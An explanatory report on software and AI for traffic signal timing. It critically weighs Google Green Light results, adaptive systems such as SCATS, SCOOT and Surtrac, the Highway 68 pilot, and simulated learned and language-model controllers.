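The stops figure is much lower than in the first announcement, as one would expect if the first few sites were the easiest to improve. Boston's staff also carried out 81 traditional retimings in the same fiscal year, but the announcement doesn't include results for those, which would have made a useful comparison.

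INRIX, a traffic analytics company, evaluated the second phase for the city. This is the closest to an independent evaluation in any of the cities' accounts, but it was not fully independent, because the City of Boston's *Project Green Light* page lists INRIX as a partner in evaluating the changes, along with Google and the city's own Traffic Management Center. The announcement gives no dates for the before and after periods and no results for similar intersections that the city left alone, so a reader can't tell how much of the 13.5 percent came from the new timings and how much from lighter traffic.

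After leaving office, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, who ran Boston's streets department during the program, published a more candid account, *Giving Boston the Green Light*, with the Eno Center for Transportation. He reports that the city has now followed recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signalized intersections, where delay fell by an average of 13 percent. He also says engineers reversed the changes at about a third of the locations because traffic hadn't improved or had got worse. If the total is about 225, about 75 intersections went back to their old timings and 150 kept the new ones.

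It isn't clear whether the 13 percent includes the changes Boston reversed. If it covers only the changes Boston kept, the average benefit across every intersection the city tried is closer to 9 percent. If it covers all of them and the reversed changes had no effect, the 150 intersections where Boston kept the changes improved by nearly 20 percent.

Reversing the failures also makes the remaining changes look better than they are. Traffic varies from week to week, so some useless changes will coincide with a few good weeks. Suppose 225 changes had no effect, and random variation moved the measured delay up or down by around 10 percent. A city that reversed the worst third would still measure an average improvement of about 5 percent at the other intersections. Boston's average is well above that, so the new timings probably did help, but the true gain at the intersections that kept them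 is likely somewhat smaller than the measured one.

The 13 percent reduction probably applies to the busiest part of the day, when the city says the recommendations work best. Franklin-Hodge estimates that drivers save tens of thousands of hours a year, which fits a peak-hour reduction better than an all-day one. At an intersection with 1,500 cars in the busiest hour and an average delay of 30 seconds, cutting that hour's delay by 13 percent would save about 1.6 hours a day, or 400 hours over 250 working days. Across 150 such intersections, the savings would total 60,000 hours. If the same cut applied all day, the total would be several hundred thousand hours, well above his estimate.

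### Seattle, Quebec City and Vancouver

Seattle was the first US city to join Google's program, but it has published no measurements of its own. The Seattle Department of Transportation's *We’re reducing emissions by optimizing signal timing in partnership with Google* names three intersections where engineers changed the timing, and quotes Google's worldwide estimates of the benefits. Scientific American later reported changes at five intersections. The department told GeekWire that two of the changes, both 10-second adjustments on 15th Avenue Northwest, had smoothed traffic through five major intersections.

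Engineers there also reversed a change after quickly seeing in Google's data that it had reduced congestion in one direction without helping the intersection or the corridor as a whole. Seattle found the service most useful for deciding which signals to investigate. Its engineers usually investigate after the public complains, whereas Green Light can scan the whole city for signals that nobody has complained about.

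Google's *Project Green Light* announcement says the Quebec City project covers thirteen intersections, but Global News' *Quebec City using artificial intelligence to manage traffic, reduce congestion* reports the city's count of eleven. The city's main example is Avenue Saint-Sacrement, where two sets of lights a couple of blocks apart were slightly out of step in the late afternoon. Google recommended reducing the lag between them by 15 seconds. Black (2025), in *Quebec first city in Canada to use AI tech*, reports that northbound traffic, the heaviest flow on that stretch, now moves more smoothly. Neither account covers southbound drivers, who pass the same signals in the opposite order and may have been slowed by the change, offsetting some of the northbound gain. The percentages the city presented were again Google's worldwide figures.

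Vancouver has no results yet from its pilot of Google's Green Light, which began on July 17, 2026 and runs until the end of 2027 at no cost to the city. According to Daily Hive, Google's recommendations are advisory, Google has no connection to the signals, and the city can leave at any time with 60 days' notice. Leaving should be easy because the signals would keep their current timings. But the city would lose the recommendations and impact reports, and it couldn't easily buy the same service elsewhere because Green Light depends on data that only Google has. The city skipped competitive bidding for that reason.

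Vancouver also won't give Google its existing timing plans. This limits what Google learns about the city's infrastructure, but Google must then infer settings that Vancouver's engineers could look up. The engineers will have to check that the inferred plan matches the real one before considering any changes.

São Paulo joined in 2026 on similar terms, with its traffic engineers choosing which changes to apply. The city has about 6,000 signalized intersections, far more than any of the cities above. Veja's *Google leva IA aos semáforos de São Paulo para tentar reduzir trânsito* reports that Green Light had already reached 83 intersections elsewhere in Brazil, with an estimated 9 percent reduction in fuel use.

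### Why Manchester ignored many recommendations

Engineers in Greater Manchester, England, which has 2,400 signals, often chose to ignore Google's recommendations. Transport for Greater Manchester, the public body that runs the signals, told Scientific American that in many places engineers had deliberately set the lights to give priority to buses or to discourage drivers from cutting through residential areas. Google's recommendations were meant to reduce stops for cars, so following them would have undone those choices.

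A red light that keeps through traffic off a residential street looks like a mistake in driving data, because cars queue there while the other road has unused green time. Bus priority can look like a mistake too. A side road might carry 10 buses an hour with 40 passengers each, while the main road carries 300 cars, most with only the driver inside. The side road carries more people, but a system that counts stopped vehicles would give the green to the main road. The engineer knows the reason for the setting, but Google can't learn it from the movement of cars.

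Matheus Vervloet, a product manager at Google Research, told Scientific American that the company chose test intersections to avoid bus lanes, bike lanes, trolleys and busy pedestrian crossings. The early figures therefore come from places where reducing stops for cars conflicts little with the needs of other road users. Cities will probably see smaller improvements downtown.

Google's page quotes David Atkin, an analysis manager at Manchester's transport body, as saying the service identified opportunities where the city had no visibility before. Manchester could find the service useful and still ignore many of its recommendations, because a system can be good at finding intersections that deserve an engineer's attention but propose the wrong changes to them.

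### The baseline problem

Henry Liu, a civil engineer at the University of Michigan, has built a similar system that uses data from connected General Motors vehicles. In an early test in Birmingham, Michigan, it cut time spent at intersections by up to 20 percent and stops by up to 30 percent. Liu told Scientific American that he doesn't give those numbers much weight. Birmingham had only fixed-time signals, set using car counts that nobody had updated recently, so almost any competent retiming would have helped.

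The two-street intersection worked through earlier shows how large this effect can be. Webster's formula gave its main street 32 seconds of green and its cross street 24. Suppose the city had last timed the signal when both streets were equally busy, and each still gets 28 seconds. Under the *Highway Capacity Manual* formula, the average delay with the old split is about 40 seconds. Moving 4 seconds to the main street brings it down to about 28, a reduction of 29 percent. (The controller would still have to extend the cross street's green for pedestrians.)

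Software that found those 4 seconds would deliver a 29 percent improvement, but an engineer with new traffic counts and a formula from the 1950s could do the same. The software would offer no improvement over that engineer's plan.

Google's early results have the same weakness. Vervloet said they came from 70 intersections, most of which weren't running adaptive control. Boston retimes its signals regularly, so its 13 percent is more impressive than it would be in a city with ten-year-old timing plans. But that figure is still measured against whatever timing each intersection had before. To learn what the AI added, a city would need to have its own engineers retime similar intersections and compare the results.

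For a city deciding whether to join, the old timing may still be the right baseline. If the city has no money for new traffic counts, its alternative to the free recommendations is no retiming at all. Birmingham's drivers did stop less often, but a percentage improvement on a neglected network doesn't measure how good the AI is or justify letting it act without an engineer.

### What the engineers contributed

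Franklin-Hodge's article is the best source on what review changed in practice. Google's system sometimes misreads the phases at complicated intersections, and engineers can spot the mistake because the dashboard shows the inferred sequence. A recommendation may also help drivers but make things worse for everyone else. In his example, a longer cycle near a train station would help traffic but make pedestrians, the main users there, wait longer. Boston also guarantees pedestrians at least 20 seconds to cross a 45-foot street, however much traffic is waiting.

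Some recommendations were caused by broken equipment or incorrectly configured plans. When a failed detector keeps the light green for an empty side street, for example, the resulting delay in the phone data looks like the effect of a split that is too long. Shortening the split would reduce the delay but leave the fault in place, while an engineer who visited the cabinet could fix the detector. Boston's engineers found hardware problems this way.

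Reviewing recommendations one at a time is less helpful for problems that involve many intersections. Green Light coordinates adjacent signals but doesn't analyze a whole corridor or network, and Franklin-Hodge warns that a local improvement could move a queue to an intersection with less room for it. An engineer looking at one recommendation on a dashboard could easily miss that problem too.

The reversals in Boston and Seattle are weaker evidence for the value of human approval than they might seem, because engineers had already approved all of those changes and about a third of Boston's still failed. The failures showed up in measurements taken afterwards, and Google's report includes a recommendation on whether to keep each change. Software could apply a simple rule of that kind by itself. People are still needed to catch harms that Google doesn't measure, such as longer waits at a crosswalk.

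A failure rate of one in three may also be fairly normal. *Systematic Data Driven Detection of Unintentional Changes in Traffic Light Plans* (Rottenstreich, Karliner and colleagues, 2024) examined changes in cycle length across more than 9,900 intersections in 10 cities and found that many of the changes increased delay. The Green Light team, which conducted the study, has an interest in this finding, and some of the changes may have been accidental. The study still suggests that Boston's reversals reflect the difficulty of timing signals as much as the quality of Google's advice.

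None of these cities has published an acceptance rate. Readers can't calculate one from Boston's first announcement, because Google analyzed hundreds of signals but doesn't make a recommendation for every signal it analyzes. Manchester's engineers "often" ignored the advice, which could mean a third of the time or nearly always. The cities also haven't reported what would have happened if their engineers had accepted the recommendations they rejected.

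Suppose a city receives 200 recommendations, accepts 100 and keeps 67 of them after measuring the results. If 67 of the rejected ones would also have worked, the engineers' choices did nothing to improve traffic, though they may have protected bus passengers or pedestrians. If only 20 would have worked, the engineers were very good at picking the ones that work. Published results would look the same in both cases. A city could find out which is true by installing and measuring a random sample of the recommendations its engineers rejected only because they expected no benefit.

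## How have signals that retime themselves performed?

Cities have used adaptive signal control since the 1970s. These systems change signal timing without anyone approving each change, whereas Boston's engineers approved each of Google's suggestions before it took effect. For *Adaptive Traffic Control Systems* (2010), the National Academies surveyed 45 agencies, mostly in North America. The road authority in New South Wales, Australia, reported that 3,500 of its 3,800 signals were adaptive. Greater Manchester, whose engineers later ignored many of Google's recommendations, reported that all 2,200 of its signals were adaptive.

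Adaptive control is less common in the United States. A federal survey, *AM Summary 2004*, counted 5,576 signals running SCATS, SCOOT or similar software. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025), 36 percent of state highway districts and 21 percent of local agencies that operated signals in 2023 used adaptive control somewhere. Most of these districts and agencies used it at fewer than a quarter of their intersections.

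### How SCATS and SCOOT decide

SCATS, developed in Sydney, and SCOOT, developed in Britain, each made up about a third of the systems in the National Academies' survey. Together they made up almost all of the large ones.

SCATS has detectors at the stop line, which it uses to measure how much of each green the traffic really used. Even in a dense queue there is a short gap between cars, so SCATS subtracts those normal gaps from the time the detector was empty and counts the rest as wasted:

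degree of saturation = (g − (T − nt)) / g

Here g is the green time, T the time during the green when the detector was empty, n the number of cars and t the normal gap between them, in seconds. Suppose 12 cars cross during a 30-second green, the detector is empty for 18 seconds, and the normal gap is 1 second. Then 6 seconds of green were wasted, and the degree of saturation is 0.8.

SCATS recalculates the timing about once per cycle. It lengthens the cycle by a few seconds if the busiest approach is close to saturation. It also moves green time between phases to even out their degrees of saturation and picks an offset from a set that engineers have stored. The signal controller can still end a green early, or skip a phase, when nobody is waiting for it.

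SCOOT has its detectors farther upstream, often just past the previous intersection, so it counts cars before they join the queue. It uses the counts to predict when each platoon will arrive and how long the queue will be. Shortly before each change of phase, it compares changing on schedule with changing up to about 4 seconds earlier or later. Once per cycle it evaluates a similar shift in the offset, and every few minutes it evaluates a longer or shorter cycle for the whole group of signals.

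Because the timing changes in small steps, one bad reading does little harm. A detector that stays broken can do more harm by pushing the timing in the same direction cycle after cycle until it reaches a limit. Engineers set those limits, chiefly the shortest and longest green for each phase and the permitted range of cycle lengths. Clearance intervals and pedestrian crossing times remain fixed, and the conflict monitor works as at any other signal.

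### How Surtrac decides

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh developed Surtrac, which has no common cycle length or stored offsets. A small computer in each cabinet plans the greens for its own intersection (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013, *SURTRAC*).

The computer uses cameras to detect approaching vehicles and groups them into clusters, which are either queues or platoons. It treats the clusters as jobs waiting for a single machine and searches for the order of serving them that gives the lowest total delay. There are too many possible orders to check every one, so it builds them up one cluster at a time. Whenever two partial schedules have served the same clusters and ended on the same phase, it keeps only the one with less delay. In the Pittsburgh pilot, it planned 120 seconds ahead and could revise the schedule every second.

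Suppose the main street has a green and a platoon of 12 cars will reach the intersection in 10 seconds and take 24 seconds to pass. Three cars are waiting on the side street, whose minimum green is 7 seconds, and each change of phase takes 5 seconds. If the signal keeps the main street green until the platoon passes, the three cars wait 39 seconds each, or 117 vehicle-seconds in all. If it serves the side street first, the three cars wait 5 seconds each and each car in the platoon loses 7 seconds, for a total of 99 vehicle-seconds, so the signal should switch. If the platoon is only 5 seconds away, the totals are 102 for staying and 159 for switching, so the signal should keep the main street green.

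With one car on the side street instead of three, keeping the main street green causes less total delay even when the platoon is 10 seconds away. If more platoons follow, the lone driver may have to wait until the main street reaches its maximum green. A program that minimizes total delay will delay a few people whenever that saves more time for many others, and the engineer's maximum green limits how long those few wait.

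Each intersection also sends its neighbors a forecast of the traffic it is about to release, which lets them plan further ahead. If a connection fails for more than a few seconds, the scheduler substitutes an estimate based on recent traffic. After a long failure, it can fall back on default green times.

The signal controller still enforces minimum and maximum green times and the transitions between phases, and in the pilot Surtrac could not change the phase order. Installers did lengthen the maximum greens to give the software more room to adjust the timing, but they stored these settings separately from the originals, so they are easy to roll back. Unlike reinforcement learning controllers, which learn by trial and error, Surtrac calculates its timing from a known model of traffic, so an engineer with the detector data could work out why it held a green.

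### Bus priority in San José

San José, California, gives software much less authority. A program tracks buses, predicts when one will reach a signal, and may only lengthen a green the bus is about to miss or shorten a red it would otherwise wait through.

Small changes in signal timing can shorten a bus's wait considerably. Suppose the bus's street is red for 45 seconds of a 90-second cycle, and the software can extend the green or start it early by up to 10 seconds. Ignoring queues, a bus that arrives at a random moment waits 11 seconds on average without priority and about 3.5 seconds with it. Most of the saving comes from buses that would have just missed the green. A wrong prediction takes at most 10 seconds from the cross street.

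This rule, like the one in an ordinary actuated signal, is simple enough for an engineer to understand completely before switching it on. The city has decided in advance that giving buses priority is worth a few seconds of other people's time, and the software cannot give that priority to anyone else.

### The Pittsburgh pilot

Surtrac's developers tested it in 2012 at nine closely spaced intersections in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighborhood. They drove the 12 busiest routes through the area with a GPS app recording, first in March under the existing signals and then in June under Surtrac. In each month they made three sets of runs in each of four periods of the day, plus one more on a Friday afternoon. Smith and colleagues report these reductions:

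| Period | Travel time | Stops | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | 30% | 29% | 48% |
| Midday | 33% | 53% | 50% |
| Afternoon rush | 23% | 9% | 36% |
| Evening | 18% | 35% | 28% |
| Overall | 26% | 31% | 41% |

These are large gains, and the old timings were not especially neglected. Eight of the nine intersections had morning and afternoon rush-hour plans from early 2011, which engineers had prepared with standard optimization software. Traffic volumes were about 5 percent higher in June, so lighter traffic doesn't explain the gains either.

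But the old signals were not coordinated outside the rush hours, and the biggest improvement came at midday. An ordinary midday plan with sensible offsets might have achieved some of that improvement without adaptive software. The afternoon rush is a harder test because the old signals were coordinated then and traffic was heaviest. Stops fell by only 9 percent during that period.

Three sets of runs per period is also a small sample, since one extra red light can noticeably change a short trip. The team weighted the routes by traffic, so the averages hide that travel got worse on at least one measure on four of the 12 routes in every period except midday. The team did not measure how long pedestrians waited, though the developers mention quicker service for pedestrians among the improvements they were still working on.

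*Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments* (Barlow, Smith and colleagues, 2014) found similar reductions at nine more Pittsburgh intersections. This makes a fluke less likely, but the same team was evaluating its own system.

Los Angeles, which built its own adaptive software, has reported smaller gains. The federal brochure *Intelligent Transportation Systems for Traffic Signal Control* reports that travel time fell by 12.7 percent and delay by 21.4 percent. Such figures are hard to compare between cities. FHWA's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* criticizes most evaluations for describing the road at length but the old signal timings in much less detail, a baseline problem that also affects Google's results.

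A better test is to let the adaptive system settle in, then switch it off for a while and run good conventional plans instead. Mesa, Arizona, let researchers do this for about 30 days. This method compares the two under nearly the same traffic, using the same detectors, but the comparison is fair only if the conventional plans are up to date.

### California's Highway 68

Miovision's retiming products wait for an engineer's approval, but the company also sells an adaptive system that changes signal timing without it. Since May 4, 2026, that system has controlled nine signals on Highway 68, a congested commuter road between Salinas and Monterey. Caltrans, California's transportation department, runs the five-year pilot with the Transportation Agency for Monterey County (TAMC). Caltrans' *Highway 68 Corridor to Move to Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes months of field testing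 before the start. TAMC's *Board Highlights May 27, 2026* (2026) explains that the agency wants to know whether roundabouts would be worth their much higher cost. The pilot's budget is about $1.2 million, or $133,000 per signal.

The signals on State Route 68 operate under supervised autonomy. According to TAMC's *State Route 68 Corridor Operations Evaluation* (2026), Miovision set limits on the signal timings with input from Caltrans. The software changes the timings within those limits, and Caltrans monitors the signals and adjusts the limits. TAMC told its board more than once that this is not a "set it and forget it" system.

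In the first results, which came from timed drives on single days, the morning peak westbound trip fell from about 44 minutes on March 17 to 38 minutes on May 12, a 13 percent improvement. The eastbound evening trip got 14 percent slower, rising from 29 minutes to 33. But another slide in the same presentation gives an eastbound evening saving of 48 seconds, the figure Monterey County Now reported. The slides don't reconcile the two evening figures, and neither deserves much confidence because they rest on so few days of driving.

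In June, Caltrans compared a week in April with a week in May. TAMC's *SR68 Corridor Operations & Safety Evaluation* (2026) includes the average delay per vehicle, in seconds:

| Traffic | April 6–10 | May 11–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, morning peak | 62 | 57 | −5 |
| Eastbound, evening peak | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| Side streets, morning peak | 55 | 66 | +10 |
| Side streets, evening peak | 46 | 74 | +28 |

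Highway drivers saved a little time, but side-street drivers lost much more. In the evening, eastbound drivers would have to outnumber side-street drivers by about 4.6 to 1 for their combined delay to fall. In the morning, 2 to 1 would be enough. The table doesn't include traffic counts, so it's unclear whether either condition held.

The April week is also a questionable baseline. According to the project's timeline, adaptive testing had resumed on March 24, so the new software may have been running the signals for part of the "before" period. If so, the true changes, good and bad, could be larger than the table shows. The March 17 drives don't have this problem because they took place during a break in testing.

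The consultants, GHD, also simulated the corridor. In their model, adaptive signals cut the morning trip from 13 minutes to 12 but left the evening trip at 17. Replacing three signals with roundabouts cut the simulated evening trip to 11 minutes.

The bottleneck at San Benancio Road helps explain the difference. In the model, the intersection let through 1,101 vehicles an hour with the old signals and 1,188 with adaptive ones, both below the count of about 1,290. When demand exceeds capacity, there is no idle green time to reassign, so the software can shift waiting from some drivers to others but can't do much to reduce how many wait. The National Academies' survey found the same pattern elsewhere. Adaptive systems could delay saturation and shorten it, but agencies had trouble seeing any benefit while it lasted.

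TAMC's *Scenic Route 68 Corridor Improvement Project Update* (August 2026) reports that 20 of the year's 25 complaints from residents concerned side streets and left turns. A city might reasonably decide to favor the highway even if those drivers wait longer. But on Highway 68, the limits were set before the complaints and the delay table came in. Choosing a longest acceptable wait for side streets at the beginning would have forced someone to make that decision openly.

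The equipment also caused problems. Caltrans had to rewire all the inputs in the older cabinets to make the new controllers reliable. In May, TAMC told its board that Miovision's data was valid, but by June Caltrans was reviewing the data's accuracy because the traffic counts had become erratic. Erratic counts are a problem for both the software, which relies on detection to choose its timings, and the evaluation, which uses the same data to assess them. The local maintenance team doesn't have the expertise to troubleshoot the system, so engineers in San Luis Obispo, more than 100 miles away by road, handle every complaint about how the signals run.

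So far, the pilot has modestly helped the main flow in the morning and clearly hurt traffic on the side streets, while the evidence for the evening is mixed. TAMC plans to evaluate the signals again in the fall, when schools are back in session.

Other current deployments have published less. City of Hayward's *Smart tech improving traffic flow on Tennyson Road, Winton Avenue/D Street* (2026) reports positive results from adaptive signals on two California corridors, but the city was assessing its own project. NoTraffic, which sells roadside sensors and software that adjusts signals, advertises benefits in Tucson and Oklahoma City. Before relying on these vendor figures, a buyer would need to know how old the previous timings were and how traffic on the side streets changed.

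### Why agencies switch adaptive systems off

Of the 45 agencies in the National Academies' survey, 38 had a working adaptive system. Five had shut theirs down, one had removed a system after a trial because it couldn't communicate properly with the controllers, and one had decided against installing one. So about one in seven of the agencies that tried adaptive control had given it up. The true share may have been higher, because the survey was aimed at agencies known to use these systems and could easily have missed some that had quit years earlier.

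None of the five shutdowns involved a reported crash or a dangerous signal. One agency had a poor detector layout and other operational problems. Another lost many of its detectors to construction while its budget shrank and its staff moved to other work. A third had operational problems and returned most of its adaptive signals to conventional coordination. In the fourth case, the system didn't work with the meters that control traffic entering a freeway. In the fifth, the agency saw no benefit and had hardware and software problems.

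Detectors matter more in an adaptive system than at an ordinary actuated signal, where a failure mostly affects one phase. An adaptive system can spread a detector's error because it also uses the vehicle count to set the cycle length or predict traffic at the next intersection. In their survey, the National Academies describe an agency that saved money by using microwave detectors on about half its roads but found them extremely unreliable. Most users were still satisfied with how their systems handled minor faults.

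Staffing was a problem even where the systems kept running. More than a quarter of the agencies had five or fewer people working on signals, and only 31 percent of users said they knew their system very well. Many agencies had bought adaptive control partly to reduce the labor of retiming. It did reduce some physical maintenance, but the National Academies explain that the work shifted from technicians to engineers, who are harder to hire, and that agencies often did not expect this when they bought the system. Sixteen years later, the same difficulty exists on Highway 68.

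Some agencies also found the software a "black box" whose behavior they struggled to explain. An engineer who can't explain why a left turn got no green can't tell whether the software made a sensible choice or has a fault. At such an agency, nominally supervised software may in practice be acting without review. The limits on it still apply, but nobody on the staff can judge whether they are right.

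Installing adaptive signals cost about $65,000 per intersection on average, as much as 14 conventional retimings at FHWA's price of $4,500 each. An agency that retimed every three years would take more than 40 years to spend that much. The comparison is a little unfair to adaptive signals, because the $65,000 often pays for detectors and communications that are useful anyway, and because adaptive signals respond on days when no stored plan fits. Even so, a road with predictable traffic should probably get a good conventional plan first, as the National Academies also advise.

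In all, 73 percent of users would have installed the same system again. The figure was about 90 percent among agencies with 50 or more adaptive intersections and 47 percent among those with fewer. A nine-signal pilot falls in the second group. The National Academies attribute the gap to the larger agencies' staff, money and attention from vendors. Agencies that were happy with their first few intersections were also more likely to expand, so some of the large systems may be large because they worked well.

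The survey is old, and cameras and communications have improved since. According to the survey, though, agencies gave up on systems mainly because they couldn't keep them supplied with good data and skilled people, and that problem doesn't depend much on the technology.

### Tuning the limits

Engineers who supervise an adaptive system spend part of their time adjusting its limits. If a new shopping center doubles the traffic on a side street, a maximum green of 25 seconds may be too short, and the software can't exceed it however long the queue gets. Limits that nobody has revised can make an adaptive signal behave much like a fixed one. That might be one reason the cycle length hardly changed through the day at the Hangzhou intersection that Wei and colleagues plotted.

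*An End-to-End Recommendation System for Urban Traffic Controls and Management* (Jin, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes software built to help with this job, also in Hangzhou. An ordinary adaptive system kept adjusting the signals, while the new software analyzed traffic data and recommended changes to the limits, such as the minimum and maximum green times. The researchers designed it to imitate and improve on what experienced engineers do. They call the approach parallel learning, with a human in the loop.

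The arrangement makes good use of the engineer's attention, because an engineer can't approve every split but can look at the crosswalk before deciding whether to raise a maximum green from 25 seconds to 35. Jin and colleagues report significant improvements in traffic efficiency over an extended period of use. The team was evaluating its own system, a weakness shared by the Surtrac pilot.

Software that learns from engineers' decisions can also repeat their biases. If they have always raised the main road's maximum green when commuters complained, the software will probably recommend raising it further, and people on the side streets will wait longer. An engineer reviewing the recommendation might catch this, or might accept it because it is familiar. If the city then let the software apply its own recommendations, the software could widen the limits that an adaptive system works within.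 Engineers would have sole control only over the settings that neither program could change, such as clearance intervals and crossing times.

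## Are learned controllers and language models ready to control signals directly?

SCATS, SCOOT and Surtrac calculate signal timings with methods that engineers designed and can inspect. Researchers have also built controllers that learn by trial and error in a simulator, and others in which a language model reads a description of the traffic and chooses the next green light. Language models aren't ready to control signals directly. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 transportation systems built around large pretrained AI models, and none of the signal-control systems had been tested on a street. Controllers that learn by trial and error are harder to judge, because good results in a simulator may not carry over to real traffic.

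### How a controller learns

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by letting it try actions and scoring the results. It needs a state (what the controller observes), a set of actions and a reward (the score). *LATS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup for traffic signals.

The controller receives five numbers for each movement through the intersection. One indicates whether the movement has a green light, and the other four are counts of stopped and moving vehicles on the lane it leaves and the lane it enters. With three lanes in and out on every side, the intersection has 36 lane-to-lane movements, so the controller receives 180 numbers in total. Every 10 seconds it picks one of eight phases. If it picks the current phase, the green continues. If it picks another, the signal shows yellow for 3 seconds and then gives the new phase 7 seconds of green.

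The reward is often the total queue length or delay with a minus sign, so that shorter queues score higher. Training aims to maximize the sum of present and future rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0.95 and each step lasts 10 seconds, a queue one minute from now counts for 74 percent as much as a queue now, and a queue five minutes from now counts for 21 percent as much. Researchers choose γ and the reward, so they decide how much slow-building congestion affects the controller's choices and whether a bus counts for more than a car.

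The controller is usually a neural network. It starts by choosing phases more or less at random, and the training program repeatedly adjusts it so that choices that led to higher rewards become more likely. Training this way on a real street would be intolerable. If training took 1,000 simulated hours, making the same 360,000 decisions at one real intersection would mean experimenting on drivers around the clock for six weeks.

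Zhang and colleagues also use a language model, but only during training. The model converts written descriptions of each intersection into lists of numbers that represent its layout and traffic. A much smaller network learns to produce similar numbers, so the finished controller runs without the language model. The researchers tested it on a simulated grid of 25 identical intersections and a more realistic network of 28 different ones in Monaco, and report that it outperformed conventional controllers, other learned controllers and language models.

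### How a language model chooses a green

*A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes HeraldLight, a system in which a language model controls the signal. Ordinary software counts the queued cars in each lane, forecasts the queues up to 40 seconds ahead and writes the figures into a prompt. The prompt also describes the intersection, the task and the required answer format. The model outputs a phase and a green time of up to 40 seconds, such as 15 seconds for east-west through traffic. A short program extracts the answer and changes the signal. The yellow and all-red times are fixed.

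The prompt includes a formula for the green time:

t = Aτ + δ

A is the longer of the two queues that the phase serves, τ is the average time each car needs to leave, and δ is a small correction. With queues of 8 and 5 cars, 2 seconds per car and a correction of 1 second, the green should last 17 seconds. A few lines of ordinary code could do this calculation and pick the phase with the most waiting cars. A language model is more useful when the prompt includes information that isn't in the queue counts, such as a report of a crash.

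Guo and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, to imitate ChatGPT's decisions. They then had ChatGPT correct the small model's mistakes and trained the Llama model on the corrections.

### What the simulations found

Guo and colleagues compared HeraldLight with conventional controllers, learned controllers and unmodified language models on simulated streets in Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. These are some of the results for one hour of traffic at 12 intersections in Jinan, with 6,295 vehicles:

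| Controller | Type | Average travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of phase | None | 584 |
| Fixed-time | Conventional | 482 |
| Max-pressure | Conventional | 283 |
| CoLight | Reinforcement learning | 284 |
| MPLight | Reinforcement learning | 300 |
| DynamicLight | Reinforcement learning | 239 |
| Hunyuan-Lite | Unmodified language model | 1,136 |
| ChatGPT-4 | Unmodified language model | 277 |
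| HeraldLight | Trained language model | 235 |

The study's fixed-time control is a weak baseline. It gave every phase 30 seconds, including left turns, and few engineers with traffic counts would choose that timing.

Max-pressure control is a better baseline. For each movement, it subtracts the queue on the road ahead from the queue waiting to enter that road, then gives the green to the phase with the largest total. It needs no training, yet it beat four of the seven reinforcement learning controllers on this data set. DynamicLight did clearly better than max-pressure, but it could also vary the length of each green, which most of the other learned controllers couldn't do. Some of its advantage may come from varying the green length, which a conventional controller could also do.

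Guo and colleagues claim that HeraldLight reduced travel time by 20 percent across all their scenarios, but on the five Jinan and Hangzhou data sets, its advantage over DynamicLight averages less than 2 percent. If DynamicLight was the comparison, nearly all of the claimed gain must come from New York. On the busier Hangzhou data set, HeraldLight had the shortest travel time, but vehicles waited an average of 120 seconds at intersections, compared with 54 under DynamicLight and 73 under fixed-time control.

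Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the good results of language models. *Chat2SPaT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that an earlier trained model, LightGPT, beat several reinforcement learning controllers in its developers' tests. When another team tried a similar idea, language models did far worse than max-pressure control.

### From the simulator to the street

A simulator can give a controller exact vehicle counts. On a real street, cameras miss cars in bad weather, and a broken detector may report a waiting car all day. A neural network will still choose a phase, normally without any warning that its training included no such data. Even accurate detectors may cover too little of the road. Zhang and colleagues simulated detectors that cover 50 meters, enough for about seven queued cars in each lane, so a queue of seven and a queue of 30 would give their controller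 much the same input.

The timing rules used in training may also differ from those on the street. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the signal can change again after 7 seconds of green, but people crossing the 80-foot main street in the earlier worked example need 30 seconds. A properly configured signal controller would keep the cross street green for that long, so a command from the learned controller to change at 7 seconds would have no effect for another 23 seconds. Developers can avoid this by training with the street's real minimum greens and pedestrian times.

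Small errors in the time needed for each change also add up. If a controller changes phases every 20 seconds and loses 3 seconds to yellow each time, yellow takes up 15 percent of each hour. Adding 2 seconds of red clearance raises the loss to 25 percent. A controller trained without red clearance will probably change phases too often.

Developers can also train controllers on many different simulated traffic patterns. Zhang and colleagues report that their controller handled patterns it hadn't seen in training better than other learned controllers, but those patterns were also simulated. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the gap between simulation and real streets as an unsolved problem for language models too.

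Neither Zhang's team nor Guo's tested its controllers on real signals. Sabir and colleagues' review doesn't show how well reinforcement learning has worked on the street, because it covers only systems built around large pretrained models and probably misses private trials. A city considering a learned controller should ask the vendor for field results, including the number of intersections, the age of the timings it replaced, what the signals did when the software failed, and how often staff had to override the software.

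### Slow and unreliable answers

HeraldLight averaged 9 seconds to produce a batch of about three decisions on one graphics card. In that time, a car at 30 mph travels 400 feet and about five cars leave a queue in each lane. Unlike traffic, a simulator can pause while the model works. Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) argue in *Virtual Traffic Police* that changing phases requires a response in less than a second.

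The delay matters less if the model sets the length of each green before it begins. It could use a forecast of the queues to start the next decision 9 seconds before the current green ends. But it still couldn't react to an unexpected car, as cheap actuated signals routinely do. Computing capacity is another limit. At the measured speed, one card could handle about six intersections with a decision every 20 seconds for each, so the 196 intersections in the New York simulation would need more than 30 cards. Larger batches, faster chips and smaller models would reduce that number.

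Unreliable decisions are a more serious objection. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations, and Wei and colleagues warn that a model might give green time to a blocked road. On the Jinan data, the average travel time under Hunyuan-Lite was nearly twice that under a controller that picked phases at random. Better models have come out since these experiments and would probably make fewer mistakes, but a city would still need to know how often a model fails at its own intersections, including in situations that occur only a few times a year.

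### A language model that adjusts another controller

In Virtual Traffic Police, a conventional controller chooses the signal phases from second to second. The language model changes some of the controller's settings when there is an incident, but does not control the lights directly. Wei and colleagues designed the system for events that would otherwise require a police officer to direct traffic.

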